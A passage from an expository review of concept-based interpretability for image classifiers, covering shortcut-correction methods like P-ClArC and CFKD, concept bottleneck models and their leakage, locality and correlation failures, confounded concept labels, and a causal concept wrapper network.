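- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.

All of them except CFKD need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. The table compares the accuracy of the CAV methods when they use true labels and when they use labels from SpRAy, for the datasets on which SpRAy produced usable labels. Each figure is the average accuracy, in percent, over the four combinations of class and shortcut.

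| Images | Uncorrected | P-ClArC, true labels | P-ClArC, SpRAy labels | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 76.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 76.2 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
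| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

Replacing true labels with SpRAy labels lowered each CAV method's average over these five rows by about 3 points, which is less than the variation from chance. On the symmetric squares, the SpRAy labels were nearly identical to the true ones, yet RR-ClArC's result differed by 7 points between the two. The researchers attribute this difference to their choice of settings, which they made using validation sets with two images in each of the smallest groups.

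The table does not show the more serious dependence on labels. SpRAy gave no usable labels on four of the nine datasets, including both versions of the blond faces, so the CAV methods could not run on those without true labels. Even where SpRAy gave usable labels, the researchers knew what they were looking for.

CFKD used no labels for the shortcut and had the best result on six of the nine datasets. Unlike the other methods, it had help from a teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Group DRO and DFR usually gained less than the CAV methods, though DFR did best on the asymmetric tissue images, with 81.8 percent.

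### Correction as a test of reliance

Correcting a network can also provide evidence about what it relied on before. P-ClArC computes a CAV v for the shortcut from images of one class and changes the activations a of every image to

a − (a · v)v + (z · v)v

where z is the average of the activations for that class's images without the shortcut. Unlike plain removal by projection, this sets the component along v to a value typical of images without the shortcut. If v is correct, those images should hardly change.

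Suppose a network gives a hand X-ray 1 point if the bones look prepubertal and 2 points if the tag is present. It predicts "pre-puberty" when the total is above 1.5. Suppressing the tag removes its 2 points.

| X-ray | Total before | Answer before | Total after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-puberty, tag | 3 | Correct | 1 | Wrong |
| Pre-puberty, no tag | 1 | Wrong | 1 | Wrong |
| Older, tag | 2 | Wrong | 0 | Correct |
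| Older, no tag | 0 | Correct | 0 | Correct |

The network relies heavily on the tag, and suppressing it changes both answers for tagged images. But the average accuracy over the four groups is 50 percent before and after suppression. An auditor who looked only at this average would miss the reliance, so it is better to count how many answers change in each group.

Retraining the later layers could then lower the threshold to 0.5, which would make all four answers correct. Accuracy on prepubertal hands without a tag would rise from 0 to 100 percent. That would suggest the network had enough information about the bones but had relied on the tag. Neither step would change anything for a network that ignores the tag and already has a threshold of 0.5.

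The test can mislead in both directions. For example, accuracy can rise because of the retraining alone. On the symmetric tissue images, P-ClArC raised average accuracy from 55.3 to 72.1 percent, but Group DRO reached 72.6 percent without suppressing any direction. To learn about the original network, researchers should therefore suppress the direction without changing the weights, and compare the result with that of suppressing a random direction.

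A lack of improvement doesn't show that the network ignores the concept either. On the symmetric blond faces, P-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy only from 38.2 to 38.8 percent, while RR-ClArC raised it to 55.8. The CAV may have been poor, since it came from very few examples, or P-ClArC may have used the wrong layer. On the asymmetric blond faces, suppression worked best at layer 1 in validation but at layer 6 on the test images.

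Like plain removal, suppressing a misnamed direction can damage even a network that ignores the shortcut. If the network's predictions on images without the shortcut change before any retraining, the suppression has probably altered more than the shortcut.

### Tampering with the concept pictures

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Brown and Kvinge, in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that someone who can alter the concept pictures can change the test result without altering the network. Subtle changes to pictures of stripes made stripes look unimportant for recognising zebras, and changes to pictures of corgis made corgis look important for recognising honeycombs.

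The altered pictures often still worked when the auditor tested a different layer, or even a network with a different design. They also misled a second method that uses CAVs to produce images. Brown and Kvinge measured the average size of the sensitivities instead of counting how many were positive, so the usual TCAV score might react somewhat differently, though the pictures determine the CAV in both cases.

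The risk is greatest when the company under audit supplies the concept pictures. Auditors can reduce it by collecting their own, not sharing them with the company, and repeating the test with pictures from another source. Repeating the test is useful even when everyone is honest, because random noise in the pictures also changed the scores.

### Explanations and high-stakes decisions

Adebayo and colleagues still see a use for concept tests. They advise choosing the suspected concept in advance and testing it against the class it might signal. This worked for visible signals in their experiments.

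In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin took a stricter view. She argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable in themselves rather than rely on post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. The planted shortcuts support her concern, because a hospital could test every concept on a radiologist's list, get reassuring scores and still deploy a network that relies on the tag. The melanoma study found similarly plausible scores for CAVs that hardly represented their concepts.

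The engineer may have no interpretable model to use instead, however, and she still has to decide whether her current one is safe. A concept test can help her look for faults. If "hospital tag" scores high, she can paste the tag into other X-rays and count how many answers change. If it was a false alarm, she loses an afternoon. Approving the model because its scores are low is riskier, since a missed fault could harm patients and the tests do little to reveal a shortcut she hasn't thought of.

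Even when she suspects a particular concept, TCAV is often not the best tool. The researchers had to paste in tags to find out which networks relied on them, and she can do the same without computing a CAV. A concept test is most useful when she has many candidates to screen or when the concept is hard to add to an image. To find shortcuts that nobody has listed, she would do better to test the network on X-rays from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. If accuracy falls sharply there, something is wrong, even if she doesn't know the cause.

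## Models built to predict through concepts

Engineers can build a model that predicts only through concepts, instead of checking afterwards whether a network relies on them. Such a model would meet Rudin's demand for inherently interpretable models, provided its concepts are what their names suggest. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older design of this kind in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Been Kim was again a co-author.

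### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions. The first, g, gives an image a score for each concept on a fixed list. The second, f, receives only these scores and predicts the class:

image → concept scores → class

Since the predicted class depends only on the concept scores, anyone can compute how changing a score affects it. Suppose f multiplies the score for "striped" by 2, adds the score for "horse-shaped", and uses the total as the zebra logit. Lowering the "striped" score from 1 to 0 then lowers the logit by 2. This requires no CAV, but people have to label the training images with every concept.

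Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee X-rays, using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and to recognise 200 species of bird from 112 attributes. On the X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best one misclassified 20 percent of photographs, compared with 17.5 percent for the ordinary network. Replacing two of the predicted concepts with a radiologist's values reduced the X-ray error to about 0.3 grades.

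As Koh and colleagues stress, these interventions change the predicted concept, not the concept in reality. Setting the score for "bone spur" to zero shows how f's prediction depends on that score, but not whether the score responds to bone spurs, because g is an ordinary neural network and can learn any cue that predicts the bone-spur label.

The bird labels make it easy for g to learn the wrong cue. Because the annotations were noisy, Koh and colleagues gave every training photograph of a species the attributes that most photographs of that species had. A network that recognised each species by its head could therefore get every wing label right without using the wings.

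### Scores that carry more than their concept

Suppose the only concept on the list is "striped" and the classes are "zebra" and "tiger". Both animals are striped, so the concept can't separate them. But if g gives zebras a score of 0.95 and tigers 0.85, f can classify every animal correctly by predicting "zebra" for scores above 0.9. If an analyst corrected a tiger's score to 1 because tigers are striped, f would predict "zebra". Researchers call this leakage because the score carries information that the concept does not.

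Leakage is most likely when engineers train g and f together, because joint training rewards g for passing on anything that helps predict the class. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained X-ray models with a single concept each. Predictors given the radiologist's true value for that concept had errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their scores must have contained more than the concept. Models with a separately trained g had errors of 0.56 to 0.79, much closer to those obtained with the true values.

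But separate training doesn't always prevent leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the 4s and 5s from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have been right 50 percent of the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time. The score for "is a 4" varies with how much a digit resembles a 4, which is related to whether the digit is odd or even.

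In another of their experiments, the class depended on three independent concepts, but the model had scores for only two. A predictor given the true labels for those two reached 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of the bottleneck's two scores also predicted the missing concept at about 0.75.

Rounding the scores to yes or no would stop the leak in the zebra example. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the digits. This is because each concept splits the images into two groups, and many arbitrary splits together can nearly identify each image.

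*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different remedy, adding a component that predicts each concept's internal representation from the concept's label alone. If the prediction is accurate, the representation can't contain much beyond the label, so zebras and tigers must get nearly the same value for "striped". *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises class information in the scores, which also reduced leakage between concepts.

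The second paper also recommends a test, which is to replace the predicted concept scores with the true values. If a model relies on what its concepts mean, this should improve its predictions. Koh and colleagues had seen a model fail this test when they gave the concepts too little weight in training. The true values made its grades slightly worse. But the test checks only f, because the true values replace the output of g. A model can pass even if g predicts the colour of the wings from the head.

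### Scores that respond to something else

Leakage and misdirected scores are different faults. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a score can misrepresent its concept without any leakage, for example when g learned the concept from a different kind of data. It also shows that f can use leaked information even when the scores represent their concepts well.

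Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to check whether a model's concept scores depended on the relevant parts of the image. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" did not highlight the leg. The researchers suspect that saliency maps may be unsuited to this task, so these results are weak evidence that the scores depended on the wrong parts of the image.

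In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested the scores more directly by blacking out parts of each image. If the score for "tail colour" depends on the tail, hiding the tail should change the score more than hiding another part does. Each concept's score runs from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

| Images | Model | Concept's own region hidden | Another concept's region hidden |
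|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Simple shapes | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Everyday scenes | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

When Raman and colleagues hid parts of the birds in images, the choice of part made little difference to the model's concept scores. They explain that the model infers the tail's colour from the head or body. This is usually correct because birds of one species look alike, but a tail-colour score that depends on the head isn't grounded in the tail.

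The simple shapes were independent of each other, and the standard model mostly used the right region. Raman and colleagues still found changes outside a concept's region that moved its score from one extreme to the other. They did not limit the size of these changes in their main test, so the altered images may have looked like nothing in the dataset. Concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers, resisted such changes somewhat better. But the table shows that their scores for the shapes depended almost as much on the wrong region as on the right one.

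Correlated concepts cause similar errors. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher generated images with two to four of six solid shapes, including a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces). In one training set, the torus and icosphere always appeared together or not at all. On test images without this correlation, a network trained on this set was 99.5 percent accurate for the torus but 43.1 percent for the icosphere.

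The model had probably learned to report an icosphere whenever it detected a torus. If no shape appears twice in an image, and two, three and four shapes are equally common, that rule would be right about 44 percent of the time.

Other pairs of shapes produced different errors. When cubes and spheres always appeared together, accuracy dropped to 66 and 78 percent respectively. When cubes always accompanied tori, accuracy fell to 44 percent for cubes and to 77 percent for cylinders, even though cylinders were not part of the correlation. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the network normally recognises cubes and cylinders from shared features, and that it did not learn those features when cubes and tori were correlated. Training a separate network for each concept largely removed this side effect.

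A correlation of 0.89 was enough to cause a problem when the network had only half the training data. When the icosphere was removed from the images, the network often still predicted one. The problem didn't show in ordinary test accuracy because the test images had the same correlation. At a correlation of 0.94, giving more weight in training to images with only one of the two shapes raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9 to 80.6 percent.

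These correlations also limit how well remedies for leakage work. If the labels for "torus" and "icosphere" are identical, an "icosphere" score that responds to tori contains no more information than the "icosphere" label, so penalizing extra information will not correct the score.

Training a model to predict through concepts can sometimes reduce its reliance on a misleading correlation. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto backgrounds so that each species had its own kind of scene in training, then shuffled the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 63 percent of the test images. The best bottleneck models, which predict a bird's attributes and then use them to predict its species, misclassified 48 percent. Many species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and was less correlated with the background than species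 was.

### Correcting confounded concept labels

The concept labels can also be confounded. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) describes a photograph in which an annotator marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green, apparently because of the colour of the scene and its reflections. The average "green back" label for this species was only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scene affects both the photograph and the label, so the concept predictor g can learn to predict a green back from green surroundings.

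Their correction uses an instrument, a variable that is related to the concept but independent of the confounder. They assume that the class determines the true concept, which then affects the image, and that

concept label = true concept + effect of the confounder

If the scene is independent of the species, averaging the labels over all photographs of a species removes the scene's effect, except for a constant shared by all species. Bahadori and Heckerman therefore replace each label with the average for its species in the first stage. In the second, they train g to predict these averages from the images. They then train f to predict the species from the new scores. The corrected model gave 0.11 for the cormorant's green back.

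In simulated data, the corrected scores were closer to the true concepts, and more data did not remove the bias from the uncorrected ones. On photographs of real birds, the model's top five guesses included the correct species 49.3 percent of the time, up from 39.5 percent.

The correction fails when the confounder is related to the class. In the lopsided set of 200 bars, averaging within each class gives every horizontal bar a "red" label of 0.9 and every vertical bar 0.1, so the label depends only on orientation. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest using corrected labels for TCAV too. With these bars, that would change the pattern CAV for "red" from (0.62, 0.78) to (0.78, 0.62), which is the CAV for "horizontal". The false sensitivity of the classifier that ignores colour would rise from 0.62 to 0.78.

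The improved accuracy on birds is also ambiguous, because some of the improvement may be leakage. The averages for 312 attributes together identify each species, so a network that recognises the species directly can reproduce them. Averaging also removes differences within a class, so a zebra born without stripes would get nearly the same "striped" label as any other zebra.

### A wrapper trained for causal effects

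In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) try to train the link between concepts and output directly. Their Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net) keeps an existing network fixed up to its last hidden layer and replaces what follows. An encoder turns that layer's activations into one vector per concept. The vector's length, between 0 and 1, indicates whether the concept is present, and its direction can describe how it appears. An output component combines the vectors in a weighted sum, so a vector of length zero adds nothing. The image can affect the output only through these vectors.

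The wrapper first learns the task and the concept labels. Training then adds three criteria:

- Necessity: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one typical of its presence should not change the output.
- Sufficiency: the separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the output that an expert would give.
- Independence: the separate contributions of all the concepts should add up to their combined effect.

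An optional fourth criterion requires each present concept to contribute at least an equal share.

The first criterion differs from necessity in Pearl's sense, which concerns removing a concept that is present. The criterion can also conflict with the task. Switching on "striped" for a plain horse gives the output component nearly the same vectors as a zebra would, so the output should change, but the criterion penalises that change. Rountree and colleagues largely avoided this conflict because they applied the criteria only to tasks with mutually exclusive concepts, such as turning left and turning right.

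The independence criterion discourages redundancy. Under the rule "red or a ladder", either concept alone adds 1 point, and both together still add only 1. A model trained to make the concepts' contributions additive would have difficulty learning this rule, even though redundant cues make a classifier more reliable.

Rountree and colleagues tested the wrapper on three tasks. In the first, a simulated aircraft follows another, with the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". In the second, a simulated car follows a track, with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right". The third task is to recognise birds from the 112 attributes. The table shows what share of the measured effect on the output passes through concepts that are present.

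| Task | Wrapper with causal criteria | Wrapper without them | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Birds | – | 91.3% | 41.6% |

The earlier model is a concept bottleneck for the birds and a wrapper with one number per concept for the other tasks. Most of the improvement comes from the architecture, in which an absent concept contributes almost nothing. The causal criteria added 6 percentage points for the aircraft and 2 for the car, and weren't used for the birds. In the driving task, the new wrapper's error in imitating the original driver was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier wrapper, though both cars completed the task.

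Rountree and colleagues compared similar situations that differed in one concept, such as climbing instead of diving, and measured how far the vectors for the other concepts moved the output. If the vector for "lead pursuit" recorded only whether that concept was present, it would be the same in both situations and have no effect. The 94.5 percent share for the aircraft therefore shows that absent concepts had little influence, but not that the vectors for present concepts carried only information about those concepts.

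A placebo concept gives more reason for doubt. When Rountree and colleagues added one to the aircraft task, the causal criteria reduced its share of the effect from 98 percent to 28 percent. In a larger version of the wrapper, its share was 36 percent even with the criteria. Accuracy on the real concepts hardly changed. Leakage is a likely explanation, because the label controls only the length of a vector and leaves its direction free to carry other information.

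On the bird data, Rountree and colleagues set each concept to "absent" in turn and measured the change in the output. In the bottleneck model, 58 percent of the total change came from concepts that were already labelled absent, which suggests that small differences between low scores carried information about the species. They say that comparing the wrapper with the bottleneck model isolates the effect of the architecture, but they gave the concept labels a weight of 1 when training the wrapper and 0.01 when training the bottleneck model. The fixed network had also been trained on about 80 percent of the test photographs, which makes the wrapper's 99.6 percent accuracy on concepts hard to interpret.

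Rountree and colleagues limit their causal claims to the concept vectors' effects on the wrapper's output. The wrapper's output component is new, so these effects don't show how the original network used the same activations. If someone wrapped the bar classifier that ignores colour and listed only "red" and "green" as concepts, the wrapper could reproduce 90 percent of the original's answers on the lopsided bars by using colour alone. All the measured effect would pass through colour, although the original doesn't use it.

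If the wrapper replaces the original model, as with the causal proxy models that Wu and colleagues proposed for text, its effects describe the system in use. But they are still effects of the concept vectors, and the wrapper's training criteria don't address whether the vector for "yellow belly" responds to the belly. Raman and colleagues asked the same question about bottlenecks.

### Concepts that affect one another

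In an ordinary bottleneck, every concept affects the class directly. Rountree and colleagues contrast this with two designs from 2025, causally reliable concept bottleneck models and causal concept graph models, which let some concepts act through others, as age can act through grey hair. With these designs, an analyst could measure a concept's total effect on the prediction, whereas changing one score in an ordinary bottleneck gives only the direct effect. The counterfactual concept bottleneck model, also from 2025, predicts how the concepts would have to change for the model to give a different answer.

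These designs describe relations between scores in more detail, but the descriptions are misleading if a score responds to something other than the concept it is named after. For example, if the "icosphere" score responds to tori, an arrow from "icosphere" to the class describes the effect of tori.

Edited images can test both steps. Heidemann and colleagues removed the bill from a photograph of a bird, and the model still predicted a black bill with high confidence. For two bill concepts, its confidence stayed high even after they removed the whole head. In an ordinary network, an unchanged output after such an edit could mean that the network doesn't detect bills, or that it detects them but doesn't use them. The concept score in a bottleneck model distinguishes these explanations. If the score doesn't change, the fault is in g. If it falls but the predicted class stays the same, the bill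 wasn't necessary for that prediction.
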